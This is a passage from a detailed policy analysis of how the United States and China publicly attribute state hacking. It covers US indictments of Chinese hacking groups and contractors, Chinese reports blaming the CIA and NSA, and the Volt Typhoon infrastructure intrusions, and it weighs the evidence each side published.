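The kind of hacking that prosecutors charged also changed. According to Hinck and Maurer, every Chinese case up to 2019 involved alleged economic espionage, in line with the distinction Holder had drawn in 2014. The Equifax case fit that distinction less clearly. Personal data on nearly half of all Americans is useful to a foreign intelligence service for much the same reasons as OPM's files, over which the United States had never charged anyone. But Equifax was a private company, and the Justice Department's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* also listed its database designs and compilations of data as stolen trade secrets.

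The APT31 case of 2024 went further, with targets that included officials in the White House and four government departments, members of Congress from both parties, some of their spouses, and campaign staff before the 2020 election. The Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* also lists companies and stolen trade secrets, but much of the hacking was political espionage. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, said that "cyber espionage will not be tolerated". A year later, the charges against i-Soon, a hacking company, listed the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia among its targets. American agencies would consider all four ministries proper targets for their own work.

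Prosecutors also treated these operations as crimes because, they said, the hackers had targeted dissidents and journalists abroad, including Hong Kong democracy activists and a religious organisation in the United States, and had carelessly broken into many computers and left them open to other intruders. Both complaints have merit, and neither depends on commercial theft. But by charging people for reading politicians' email, the United States gave up much of the protection that the older distinction offered its own hackers.

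### From a hacker to a ministry

The case against APT10 shows how weak the last link in an accusation can be. The two defendants, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, allegedly helped break into companies that run other firms' computer systems. Once inside, the group stole administrators' passwords and used them to reach the clients' networks. It packed the data it wanted into encrypted files and moved them through another client's computers before taking them out. Through these intrusions, it reached victims in at least 12 countries. In a separate campaign, it stole personal details of more than 100,000 members of the US Navy.

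The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* ties the men to the hacking through the tasks they performed. According to prosecutors, both registered internet domains and other infrastructure for the group. Zhu also carried out intrusions and recruited others, and Zhang wrote and tested malware. Prosecutors said that both men worked for Huaying Haitai and acted "in association with" the MSS's Tianjin bureau, but the announcement did not identify a contract, a payment or an officer who gave them orders. Hinck and Maurer call the two men MSS officers, which goes beyond what prosecutors said. Rosenstein used similar wording to the prosecutors in the Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, saying that "in some cases" the United States knew which individuals worked in association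 with the Chinese government.

The i-Soon charges give much more detail about who did the hacking and for whom. The Justice Department (2025) identified eight employees by their jobs: the chief executive, Wu Haibo, the chief operating officer, the sales director and five technical staff. It linked the company to the state through its customers, saying that between about 2016 and 2023 i-Soon sold or offered stolen data to at least 43 bureaus of the MSS or the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The company charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and it trained police employees to hack for themselves. Prosecutors also charged two police officers, Wang Liyu and Sheng Jing, whom they accused of directing some of the hacking of China's critics abroad.

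Two freelancers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, were charged on the same day, and the evidence links them to both an attack on the US Treasury and, less directly, the two ministries. Intruders broke into the Treasury in late 2024. Investigators traced the attack to rented servers, and the servers to an account that Yin and his associates had set up and also used to lease servers for other hacking. Zhou had used i-Soon, whose main customers were the ministries, to sell data that Yin stole. Each step is plausible, but together they show only that one of the alleged attackers belonged to a market in which the ministries were the main buyers, not that a ministry ordered the attack.

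That difference affects how much blame falls on Beijing. In some cases the ministries asked i-Soon to break into a particular target. In others the company hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer, so a government can truthfully deny ordering many of the intrusions it later paid for. Some of the freelancers' customers had no connection to the Chinese government. One company could therefore occupy several positions in the same year on the scale of relationships that Egloff and Smeets describe.

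In February 2024, a year before the charges, someone posted a large collection of i-Soon's internal files online, including employees' chats and records of contracts with Chinese agencies. No other company in the table has had so many of its internal files made public. The leak gave outsiders a source other than prosecutors, and it makes i-Soon's commercial relationship with the state hard to dispute. However, no court has tested the charges against the individuals, who all remained at large when prosecutors announced the case.

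In November 2026 the White House again referred to charges against 12 Chinese hackers and law enforcement officers. The release did not identify them, according to EconoTimes' *White House Says Department of Justice Charged 12 Chinese Hackers*. The White House was probably referring to the March 2025 case, which matches in both the number and description of those charged.

### From national to allied accusations

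The United States made its first accusations alone. This began to change in December 2018, when twelve allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Australia, issued statements condemning China over the APT10 case.

In July 2021 the coalition grew much larger. Early that year hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server software to break into organisations around the world. The United States and Britain blamed groups linked to the Chinese state, and the European Union and NATO joined the condemnation. The European Union made the weaker claim that the hackers had operated from Chinese territory, without saying that they worked for the Chinese government.

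The Justice Department published the APT40 charges at the same time. *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* quotes Lisa Monaco, the deputy attorney general, referring to "today's international condemnation". But the charges covered hacking between 2011 and 2018, not the Exchange hack. They named officers and described in detail how the MSS had used a front company, with a university in Hainan handling its payroll and providing a mailing address. The governments, which did not have to satisfy a grand jury, had accused China over Exchange within months, but American prosecutors did not announce charges against an individual over it until 2025.

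A joint statement is harder for China to dismiss as part of its quarrel with Washington. It also makes a return to silence harder, because the United States has to share evidence to persuade its allies, and each ally can then decide what to publish. When US prosecutors announced the APT31 charges in 2024, Britain issued its own accusation on the same day. The same hackers had targeted 43 accounts belonging to members of the British parliament, so Britain had no reason to wait for an understanding between Washington and Beijing. Allied support had limits, however. Hinck and Maurer found in 2020 that no American ally had brought its own criminal charges blaming a state for hacking.

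### The few arrests

Police had arrested only 6% of the people in Hinck and Maurer's data. Prosecutors announced the arrest of only two of the 39 defendants in the table, the Malaysian businessmen Wong Ong Hua and Ling Yang Ching, whom they accused of profiting from APT41's thefts from video game companies. Malaysia arrested them in September 2020 at America's request, according to the Justice Department's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*. The five Chinese defendants stayed in China.

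The most important arrest was that of Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer, in a case that did not at first involve hacking. Belgium extradited him to the United States in October 2018 to face charges of stealing trade secrets from aviation companies. An American jury convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. The trial gave the United States a rare chance to test its evidence against a Chinese intelligence officer in court. Xu served only part of his sentence before returning to China in a prisoner exchange in November 2024, which shows that an arrest can also give the two governments a prisoner to trade.

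Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan in July 2025 at the request of the United States, which sought his extradition. US prosecutors accused him of stealing COVID-19 research and taking part in the Exchange intrusions while working for a Shanghai company under the direction of the MSS.

Contractors may be easier to catch than soldiers because they are freer to travel and have more business abroad. But anyone who stays in China is still very unlikely to be arrested. The more common penalty is that defendants cannot safely visit the United States or any country that might extradite them there. That may worry the younger hackers whom American officials had in mind in 2014, but it is unlikely to worry the official who buys the stolen data.

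### Whether charges change behaviour

Goldsmith and Williams called the strategy "a magnificent failure". They argued mainly that an indictment only embarrasses a few people and keeps them from travelling, and they saw no reason for leaders in Beijing to avoid this by giving up stolen information that may be worth billions of dollars to China. Thefts described in the 2017 and 2018 charges had taken place after Xi's 2015 promise, and American officials were reporting that commercial theft had returned to full strength. Goldsmith and Williams concluded that the supposed norm against such theft did not exist.

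Goldsmith and Williams also thought the charges could do harm. They could expose American surveillance methods, and announcing large losses without effective punishment would suggest to other potential attackers that the government cannot defend itself. Goldsmith and Williams based their verdict only on the public record and officials' stated aims. They accepted that indictments might work together with tariffs or secret cyber operations in ways that outsiders could not see.

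The replies mostly accept that indictments do not deter hacking, but dispute that deterrence is the right test. *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (Bund, 2020) compared the PLA indictments of 2014 and 2020 and argued that the United States was now pursuing several separate aims, with audiences beyond China's leaders. Hinck and Maurer agree that charges do not appear to hurt other states enough to make them stop. They compare indicting hackers to policing organised crime, which reduces the criminals' gains but never ends the crime. Williams was not persuaded, and in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* he called indictments alone "a hopelessly anemic response" to a breach the size of Equifax's.

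The later cases support those who doubted that charges would deter hackers. While i-Soon was in business, the United States charged people connected with four similar companies: Boyusec, Huaying Haitai, Chengdu 404 and Hainan Xiandun, the front company in the APT40 case. i-Soon continued to operate despite these charges. Yin allegedly hacked from 2013 until the end of 2024, a period that includes every US indictment for Chinese state hacking up to then. This evidence is biased, because people who were scared into other work do not appear in later indictments. It shows that charges failed to deter many hackers, but they may have deterred others.

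The other aims have done better, though unevenly:

- Allies. This is the clearest success. The APT10 charges gave twelve governments a specific case to condemn, and many more joined in 2021.
- Norms. Hinck and Maurer credit the 2014 charges with helping to produce the 2015 commitment and a similar one by the G20 group of large economies. They concede that the threat of further charges did not make China keep it.
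- Disruption. Courts let the FBI seize hundreds of accounts, servers and domain names in the APT41 case, and Microsoft blocked the group's access to its customers' systems. Boyusec and Hainan Xiandun both disbanded. But hackers can rent new servers and register new companies, so the effect may not last.
- Victims. Companies want the government to respond, and a firm that can blame a foreign state may face fewer questions about its own security.
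- Travel. The restriction is real for the people charged, but Hinck and Maurer regard its effect on recruitment as an open question.

*Disrupt, Don't Indict*, a 2020 Just Security article, argues that the United States should stop indicting state hackers and disrupt their operations instead. In practice, prosecutors have done both, since the same investigation can support an indictment and a seizure. A secret operation would also not help allies or victims.

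Hinck and Maurer warn that once charges become routine, silence is more likely to look like acceptance. They cite draft conclusions by the United Nations' International Law Commission under which a failure to object can count as evidence that a practice is lawful. Goldsmith and Williams see the opposite danger, that an accusation without punishment looks weak. An American government that wanted to tolerate a Chinese operation would therefore risk looking weak if it accused China and seeming to accept the operation if it said nothing, and the second risk has grown with every indictment.

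It might not be able to guarantee silence either. The Justice Department decides independently whether to bring charges, although a small group of officials from the White House and other departments may discuss when to publish them. Diplomats can more easily hold back the penalties that follow. In December 2018 the Justice Department wanted sanctions on several companies to accompany the APT10 charges, but the Treasury objected because of the trade dispute with China. The charges went ahead without the sanctions, which is very close to accusation without retaliation. By March 2024 the Treasury was less reluctant, and it imposed sanctions on two of the APT31 defendants the day prosecutors announced the case.

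All of this restraint followed theft and espionage. Some of the Chinese defendants face counts of damaging computers, and APT41 allegedly used ransomware against an anti-poverty charity, but the US did not accuse China of ordering sabotage in any of the cases in the table. Of the 24 cases that Hinck and Maurer studied, only two concerned attacks on critical infrastructure, and the defendants in both were Iranian.

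## 2020 to 2023: Chinese agencies begin to accuse the CIA and the NSA

While American prosecutors were charging Chinese hackers by name, Chinese officials denied each charge and accused the United States of hacking in return, but they rarely disclosed specific attacks, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China accuses US of tens of thousands of cyberattacks* (2022). One likely reason is that China had long maintained that technical attribution was nearly impossible, as LeidenAsiaCentre's *The Evolution of Chinese Perspectives on Cyber Deterrence and Attribution* recounts, so it could not easily announce that it had traced a hacker. China later began to build the ability to trace attacks, and Chinese security companies started to publish accusations.

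### Qihoo 360 and the CIA's leaked tools

In March 2020 Qihoo 360, one of China's top security companies, accused the CIA of hacking Chinese organisations between September 2008 and June 2019. A competitor, Qi An Xin, had published a similar report six months earlier, according to Hackett's *China's new, combative response to hacking from the U.S* (2020). Qihoo made the accusation in a blog post signed "kate", *The CIA Hacking Group (APT-C-39) Conducts Cyber-Espionage Operation on China's Critical Industries* (2020). The alleged victims included research institutes, oil companies, internet companies and government agencies. In civil aviation, Qihoo said, the hackers mainly targeted the developers of flight control, freight and passenger systems. It speculated that the CIA could use this access to track important people's travel.

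The attribution depended on Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. Qihoo said that malware it had captured in China matched the leaked documents in its control commands, encryption and other details, and that the hackers had compiled their code during working hours on the American east coast. Qihoo also argued that the American government had in effect confirmed the documents were real by prosecuting a former CIA employee, Joshua Schulte, for giving the agency's secrets to WikiLeaks.

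Qihoo's most important claim was that the group had used Fluxwire, one of the tools in the documents, in China since 2010. Others could try to imitate the tools once WikiLeaks had described them in 2017, so earlier use is much better evidence against the CIA. But readers have to trust Qihoo on the dates, because it disclosed only part of its data, citing national security. Qihoo was also careless in places. CPO Magazine pointed out that it called Vault 7 a "core cyber weapon", when Vault 7 is the name of the whole collection of documents. The basic method was sound, however, and The Hacker News (2020) noted that Kaspersky and the American company Symantec were tracking hacking in other countries that Vault 7 had also linked to the CIA.

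### Pangu Lab and the missing key

Another Chinese company, Pangu Lab, made a stronger technical case against the NSA in *Bvp47 Top-tier Backdoor of US NSA Equation Group* (2022). In 2013 its researchers had found a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return, on a computer in what they called "a key domestic department". The intruder activated it by hiding data in the opening message of a connection, which security devices usually do not inspect. The researchers could run the program but could not control it, because it accepted commands only from someone with the right private key, a secret number they did not have.

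In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large set of hacking tools. It said they came from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for hackers most analysts believe are part of the NSA. Pangu found the missing key among the files and used one of the leaked tools to activate the backdoor. To connect the files to the NSA, Pangu cited a sixteen-character code that appears in an NSA manual from the Snowden era and in 47 of the leaked files, all related to a tool called SecondDate.

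Nobody can feasibly work out a private key of this kind from the backdoor alone, so the match is good evidence that the backdoor and the leaked tools have the same author. It is weaker evidence about who broke into the Chinese computer, because anyone could have used the tools or built a matching backdoor after the leak. The case again depends on when the investigators found the backdoor, and outsiders have only Pangu's word for the date. Pangu published a long description of the code, along with the file's size and its hash, a digital fingerprint that other companies can search for in their collections. But the American cryptographer Matthew Green called the report confusing, according to iTnews' *Chinese researchers attribute 'top-tier' backdoor to NSA Equation Group*.

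### From occasional reports to a campaign

Chinese accusations became much more frequent in 2022. In *Rules of virtual engagement* (2022), published that September, Lu Chuanying, who helped lead the joint American and Chinese study of attribution, wrote that the Chinese disclosures had changed both countries' previous stance. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the American security company SentinelOne, traces the change to July 2021, when the United States and its allies condemned China over the Microsoft Exchange hack. They were the largest group of countries to have made such a coordinated accusation, according to Carnegie Endowment (2021).

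Cary, writing for SentinelOne, argues that the allied condemnation annoyed Beijing enough to start a media campaign. The Global Times, a state newspaper, mentioned the NSA only twice in 2021, neither time about a particular hack. In 2022 it mentioned the agency 24 times in connection with hacking tools or operations. State media also began to publish articles in English alongside the technical reports, which suggests that foreign readers were an important audience. The timing supports Cary, but the Qihoo and Qi An Xin reports came before the allied condemnation, so it can explain only why the accusations increased.

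The delay before some of these accusations also bears on open secrets. According to Pekingnology's *Chinese cybersecurity lab discovers US backdoor at Chinese systems*, Pangu had found the backdoor at least twice by 2015 but published nothing about it until 2022. SentinelOne thinks Chinese companies had probably written reports of this kind since at least 2016 and held them back as a matter of policy. If so, China believed for years that it knew who had attacked it and did not expose the operation.

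There is no public sign that the Americans knew what the Chinese investigators had found, so what looks like mutual silence may have been only China's. Beijing was loudly accusing the United States in general terms, using Snowden's documents, and may have kept its own findings secret mainly to protect its methods or avoid embarrassment. The silence concerned espionage, and China ended it without any obvious change in what the Americans were doing.

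### The hack of Northwestern Polytechnical University

The most detailed Chinese accusation of these years concerned Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which specialises in aerospace and marine technology. It was a natural target for American intelligence. The United States restricts the university's access to American technology and says the university helps the PLA develop missiles and aerial and underwater drones, according to TRT World. In 2021 an American court sentenced a Chinese man, Shuren Qin, to two years in prison for exporting marine technology to the university without licences.

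On 22 June 2022 the university announced that foreign hackers had attacked it, and the Xi'an police opened an investigation. Staff and students had received malware in emails about research reviews. Times Higher Education reported that the university said at the time that the emails had not caused a massive data leak.

CVERC and Qihoo 360 blamed the NSA on 5 September, in CVERC's *西北工业大学遭美国NSA网络攻击事件调查报告(之一)*, the first of two reports. They said that TAO had attacked targets across China more than ten thousand times in recent years and stolen over 140 gigabytes of data. It had allegedly used 41 tools and 54 intermediate computers in 17 countries against the university. CVERC claimed to have evidence about 13 people who had launched attacks on China from the United States, and more than 60 contracts through which NSA cover companies had obtained equipment and services from American telecommunications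 firms.

The two reports describe an operation with several stages:

1. The hackers broke into servers in other countries, mostly China's neighbours, through two unpublished flaws in an old operating system, SunOS. They sent their commands through these servers to hide where they came from.
2. They took over computers at the edge of the university's network and installed SecondDate, which intercepts passing traffic.
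3. When someone at the university opened an ordinary website, SecondDate diverted the connection to a server called FoxAcid, which attacked the person's browser.
4. Once inside, the hackers installed a program called NOPEN for remote control and another, Drinking Tea, that recorded administrators' passwords. A third, Toast Bread, removed their traces from the logs.
5. With stolen passwords they entered the networks of Chinese telecommunications operators and looked up personal data on people in sensitive positions.

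CVERC's second report, on 27 September, was mainly about the last stage. It accused TAO of "infiltration and control" of Chinese infrastructure, and of controlling telecommunications networks in at least 80 countries, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university, INFRASTRUCTURE, & ~80 countries*. The newsletter asks whether Americans would call it war if China did the same to AT&T. However, CVERC described in detail only the theft of passwords, network settings and customer records. The same access might have let the hackers disrupt the networks, but CVERC gave no example of them trying or preparing to do so. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman condemned the hacking and demanded that it stop, but as in other cases, the accusation led to no public retaliation.

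### Why CVERC blamed the NSA

The first report named the NSA but did little to explain how the investigators had reached that conclusion. The second gave five reasons.

- Working hours. Some of the tools needed a person at the keyboard, and 98% of the attacks fell between 9 a.m. and 4 p.m. on the American east coast. None fell on an American weekend, Memorial Day or Independence Day, and the hackers were inactive every Christmas.
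- Language. The hackers used American English, American keyboards and English-language software.
- A mistake. One hacker ran a script without changing its settings, and the error message revealed a folder called "autoutils" on the hacker's own computer. CVERC said that TAO used this name for its tools.
- Tools. Sixteen of the 41 tools were identical to ones the Shadow Brokers had leaked, and 23 more were 97% similar. The remaining two had no match but needed to work with other TAO tools.
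- Dates. Some of the intrusions took place before the leak, when few people outside the NSA could have had the tools.

The evidence about working hours is weaker than CVERC claimed. Baidu Baike's *关于西北军工高校发现美丽国 NSA 网络攻击* (2024), a copy of both reports from a Chinese online encyclopedia, gives exact starting times for fourteen intrusions. Five of them, including the one with the revealing error message, fall outside the hours that supposedly contain 98% of the attacks. CVERC may have chosen unusual examples, and an American could work late, but CVERC did not publish a full list of attacks, so readers cannot check the percentage. The holidays are better evidence of an American attacker than the hours, because Canada and much of Latin America share the time zone but do not observe Memorial Day.

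Victims do not normally learn what keyboard or software an intruder has. CVERC's Chinese text says that the team noticed the hackers' habits while tracking and "counter-penetrating" (反渗透) them, and then marks an omission. If that means Chinese investigators broke into the hackers' own computers, it would explain how they knew about the keyboards and software and why they did not elaborate.

The tools are the best evidence, but they raise the same problem as Pangu's backdoor. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022), some researchers doubted the accusation because it involved a tool that was more than ten years old and had leaked more than five years earlier. Old tools would not be surprising in an old operation, and CVERC's references to successive Christmases show that it was describing several years of activity. But CVERC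 replaced the last two digits of every year with crosses, so readers cannot tell which intrusions happened before the leak, or whether any of this evidence concerns the emails of 2022.

### What CVERC withheld

Besides the years, CVERC concealed the last digits of the internet addresses and the countries of the European and Asian partners it credited. It named Robert Joyce, TAO's head from 2013 to 2017, and described his career from high school onwards. It also gave the alias "Amanda Ramirez", under which an NSA employee had allegedly bought internet domains, and the names of two alleged cover companies. But it did not name the 13 people. In September 2023 the Global Times, citing CVERC, reported that investigators had identified the NSA staff behind the attack and would disclose this "in due course", as the blogger Dissent noted in *Identity of NSA hacker behind cyberattack on China's leading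 aviation university identified* (2023). Apart from Joyce, who by 2022 was the NSA's head of cybersecurity, China named no NSA staff it accused of hacking until 2025, and then in a different case.

CVERC also published an analysis of SecondDate that month. The Dutch researcher Peter Koop told the Washington Times that SecondDate was a method of attack, not malware, and that it was hard to say whether China had detected it or was guessing (Lovelace, 2023). His first point is hard to reconcile with Pangu's examination of more than 90 leaked programs connected with SecondDate. The Australian security researcher Lina Lau reviewed the Chinese reports in *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China's lense* (inversecos, 2025). She lists hashes for one SecondDate file, which others can use to look for it, but stresses that no independent source has verified the allegations.

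### Wuhan and the ministry's WeChat account

In July 2023 Chinese accusers gave outsiders even less evidence to check. The Global Times reported that the United States had hacked equipment at the Wuhan Earthquake Monitoring Center, and the head of the security company Antiy was among those making the claim. Seismic readings have military uses, such as detecting underground explosions, so the center was a conceivable target. According to SentinelOne, the story supposedly came from a report by CVERC and Qihoo 360, but neither had posted such a report on its website. State media then promised that the authorities would expose a secret American reconnaissance system, but SentinelOne found no sign of a report on that either.

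At about the same time, the MSS, a ministry that had usually kept its work secret, opened a public account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service. It soon published reports of catching four spies, and said that three worked for the United States and one for Britain. These were human agents, not hackers, but the cases are useful for judging Chinese accusations in general. SentinelOne reports that American officials, speaking off the record, confirmed one of the three American cases to journalists, so in that case an accusation that China published without much evidence was true.

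### How good the evidence is

Cary's main criticism is that Chinese reports mostly recycled old American leaks until 2023, and that Chinese accusers then stopped even pretending to offer technical proof. A Chinese industry association's 2023 review of American hacking had nearly 150 citations, fewer than a third of them to Chinese companies. Western security companies usually publish data that lets other firms search for the same intruder, and Cary argues that accepting less from Chinese companies would let Beijing lie with impunity. SentinelOne suggests that Chinese companies probably don't publish more because of state secrecy laws. Qihoo's 2020 statement about national security fits that explanation.

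The criticism is fair for most of the reports and clearly right about Wuhan, but SentinelOne goes too far in saying that China has offered no reasonable evidence beyond recycled leaks. Repeating a leaked document is different from using it to identify malware found in a Chinese network. Investigators everywhere compare new malware with known tools, as American prosecutors did in the NotPetya case. Pangu did this well, and other researchers with the file could repeat its cryptographic match.

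Chinese officials had long complained that American accusations lacked evidence too, and even in the 2014 indictment prosecutors explained little about how they knew what the officers had done. Levite and colleagues include a chapter on the problem of "ill-substantiated" attribution in their joint study. Both governments protect their sources because published evidence can show hackers how they are tracked. In *Beijing Takes Another Jab at the United States's Cyber Operations*, OODA Loop asks what China would gain by publishing more, when years of Western reports have shown Chinese hackers how their opponents track them and the West knows little about how China tracks Western hackers. Unit 61398's quick changes to its domain registrations after Mandiant's report support the idea that hackers learn from such reports.

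However, the two governments do not withhold equally. The table compares the 2014 indictment with CVERC's two university reports, which were the most detailed Chinese accusations against the NSA before 2024.

| | US indictment of five PLA officers (2014) | CVERC and Qihoo 360 on the university (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators published | Full domain names, names of malicious files, dates of individual acts | Names of tools, one error message, masked internet addresses, dates without years |
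| Named persons | Five officers, with photographs and the acts alleged against them | TAO's former head and one alias; 13 others identified but not named |
| Independent corroboration | Mandiant had already published the same street address and one of the same aliases | Leaked files that resemble most of the tools, but by CVERC's own comparison; unnamed foreign partners |
| Legal test | A grand jury approved the charges; no trial | Police opened an investigation; neither report announced charges |

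The indictment does better on every row. A company could search its records for the domains prosecutors listed to find out whether the hackers had been in its network, which it could not reliably do with a masked address. On the last row the difference is smaller than it looks, because a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side. An indictment and a technical report also have different purposes, though American technical advisories have advantages too. In August 2025, the NSA (2025) and other American and foreign agencies issued one about Chinese hackers. Such partners may all rely on the same intelligence, but they publicly accept responsibility for the accusation, which CVERC's anonymous partners did not.

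Although the published evidence is weak, it is more likely than not that the NSA broke into the university at some point. The university did military research, the NSA's job is to collect foreign intelligence, and most of the tools that CVERC described closely resemble leaked ones that probably came from the NSA. The published evidence does not establish when the agency broke in, how much it took, who the 13 people were, or whether it controlled networks in 80 countries.

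The American government's responses have not settled the matter. The US embassy in Beijing did not immediately reply to reporters in September 2022, and the NSA declined to comment a year later. When Lau's review drew new attention to the case in February 2025, a senior NSA official gave The Washington Times (2025) a long statement that criticised Chinese hacking but did not deny the attack on the university. The agency had avoided the question for years, so its failure to deny the attack is not an admission.

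## 2023 to 2024: Volt Typhoon and a private acknowledgement in Geneva

Until 2023, the two governments accused each other almost entirely of stealing information. Then American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had broken into power and water companies and stolen little except passwords and plans of the equipment. The hackers had not disrupted anything, so the accusation depended on inferring the purpose of their access. Microsoft named the group Volt Typhoon, using "Typhoon" for groups it links to China.

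### The first warning and the router operation

On 24 May 2023 CISA and partner agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint advisory about the group. It mainly covered living off the land, a method in which intruders use the legitimate tools already on a victim's computers so that they look like ordinary administrators. Microsoft published its own findings the same day, saying that the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States (quoted in Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK*, 2024). Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, has military bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan.

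American officials also still talked about theft. Jen Easterly, CISA's director, began her statement on the advisory by recalling years of Chinese operations to steal intellectual property and sensitive data, MeriTalk reported. China's Foreign Ministry called the advisory a "collective disinformation campaign" and said its chain of evidence was broken, according to Caixin's *Beijing Dismisses Western Intelligence Allegations of Chinese Hacking* (2023).

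The hackers hid where they came from by sending their traffic through hundreds of routers they had infected in American homes and small offices, which they controlled together as the "KV Botnet". Most were old Cisco and NetGear models that no longer received security updates. In December 2023 a court allowed the FBI to delete the malware from these routers and cut them off from the machines that controlled them, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The fix was temporary, because restarting a router removed the FBI's protection and left the router open to reinfection.

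Reuters revealed the operation on 29 January 2024, two days before the Justice Department confirmed it, as SC Magazine's *Feds untether hundreds of routers from Volt Typhoon botnet* noted. In the official announcement, FBI director Christopher Wray said China's hackers were "pre-positioning to cause real-world harm" in the event of conflict. He and the heads of CISA, the NSA and the White House cyber office testified to a House committee about the threat the same day.

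Wray's accusation was more serious than those in the indictments but less specific. The Justice Department did not announce charges or say which Chinese unit the hackers worked for. The FBI had acted only on machines inside the United States, and most of the owners did not know their machines had been hijacked. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the United States had jumped to an unwarranted conclusion and was itself the biggest perpetrator of cyberattacks, according to Business Today's *China US now spat over cyber espionage accusations* (2024).

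### Why the agencies inferred preparation for sabotage

In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI set out their reasons in a second joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They had confirmed break-ins at organisations in the mainland United States and its territories, mainly in communications, energy, transportation, and water and wastewater. Some victims were small organisations that provided critical services to larger ones or to important places. The agencies saw signs that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

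The break-ins usually followed the same course. The hackers studied the organisation and its technical staff, got in through a flaw in equipment at the edge of its network, and obtained an administrator's password. They used it to reach the server that held everyone else's passwords and copied its contents. After that they did very little except explore the network and return to copy the passwords again, so that they kept their access when people changed them. At one organisation they probably took the data from three such servers over four years.

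The US agencies concluded with "high confidence" that the hackers were positioning themselves to reach and disrupt the computers that run physical equipment. The table lists the agencies' main observations and other possible explanations for each.

| What the agencies reported | Why it suggests sabotage | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Victims included water utilities and small local suppliers | Such organisations hold few secrets that a foreign government would want | Some may serve military bases or offer a way into larger organisations |
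| The hackers did little once they had passwords, but renewed them for years | A spy would normally keep collecting documents | An intelligence service may keep access in reserve for future spying |
| They took diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear | A saboteur needs to know how the equipment works | Military planners study a rival's infrastructure for other reasons, including bombing |
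| Over nine months at a water utility, they reached a server next to the control equipment, with saved connections to treatment plants, wells and a substation | The server was a route to the equipment | Servers that administrators use are also good places to find passwords |
| They entered a control system in one case, and in others tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment | Control equipment contains little worth stealing | They may have been testing how far their access reached |

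Each alternative can explain one or two of these observations, but only pre-positioning comfortably explains all of them. The last row is the hardest to explain as espionage. Companies including Secureworks and Bitdefender had also reported intrusions by the same group, so the case does not depend entirely on government investigators.

This inference has limits. The agencies did not publish an order, a plan or any destructive code, and the hackers had not disrupted anything by April 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025). The agencies mostly found the hackers in office networks and described a few selected cases in which the hackers moved toward control equipment, so readers cannot tell how many victims were in real danger of disruption. Only the American agencies expressed "high confidence". Canada thought the direct threat to its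 infrastructure was probably lower, and Australia and New Zealand said only that theirs could be vulnerable.

Even if the agencies are right about pre-positioning, the access doesn't show that anyone in Beijing had decided to use it. China might want the access to strike at the start of a war over Taiwan, to retaliate for an American attack, or to deter the United States from entering a war. All three involve preparing for sabotage, but they would lead to attacks in different circumstances. The agencies were highly confident about what the hackers were preparing, but only "concerned about the potential" that the hackers would use their access during a crisis.

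### CVERC blames a ransomware gang

American officials explained why they thought the hackers were preparing for sabotage in much more detail than why they thought the hackers were Chinese. CVERC concentrated on that gap. On 15 April 2024 it published *Volt Typhoon* (2024) with Qihoo 360 and a national virus laboratory. They complained, fairly, that Microsoft and the Five Eyes agencies had called the group Chinese without giving any details of the attribution. They then tried to work out for themselves who the hackers were:

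1. They collected the 29 samples of files that Microsoft and the agencies had published as traces of the group.
2. They searched for the samples in VirusTotal, Google's public service for checking suspicious files, and found 13 of them, which it associated with five internet addresses.
3. They found all five addresses in a report by ThreatMon, an American security company, about Dark Power, a gang that encrypts victims' files and demands a ransom.
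4. They concluded that Volt Typhoon was more likely to be a criminal group.

The third step is much too weak to support the conclusion. Two of the five addresses were associated with all 13 files, as one would expect of ordinary internet services that many programs contact. ThreatMon dated Dark Power's first known attacks to January 2023, long after the earliest Volt Typhoon activity, though CVERC assumed that the gang had started earlier. These hackers also stayed quiet for years, while a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid. They rarely used malware once inside a network, so file samples were not the best evidence of who they were.

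CVERC also proposed a financial motive. The hearing on 31 January took place days before the deadline for the president's budget request. Microsoft had recently won defence work, as had Lumen, the telecommunications company whose researchers had linked the botnet to Volt Typhoon. Security agencies and their suppliers benefit from a frightening threat, but that does not show they invented Volt Typhoon.

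The Foreign Ministry adopted CVERC's conclusion the same day. According to the Global Times, ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that Volt Typhoon was actually Dark Power and had no state sponsor. This went well beyond China's usual blanket denials, because it addressed some of the published evidence and named another culprit, which outsiders could check.

### The researchers object

The contents page of ThreatMon's report referred to a list of internet addresses that was missing from the text. CVERC's analysts found the list hidden under the picture on the back cover. In its second report, on 8 July 2024, CVERC cited an anonymous source at ThreatMon to claim that American intelligence agencies were responsible for the change to the report.

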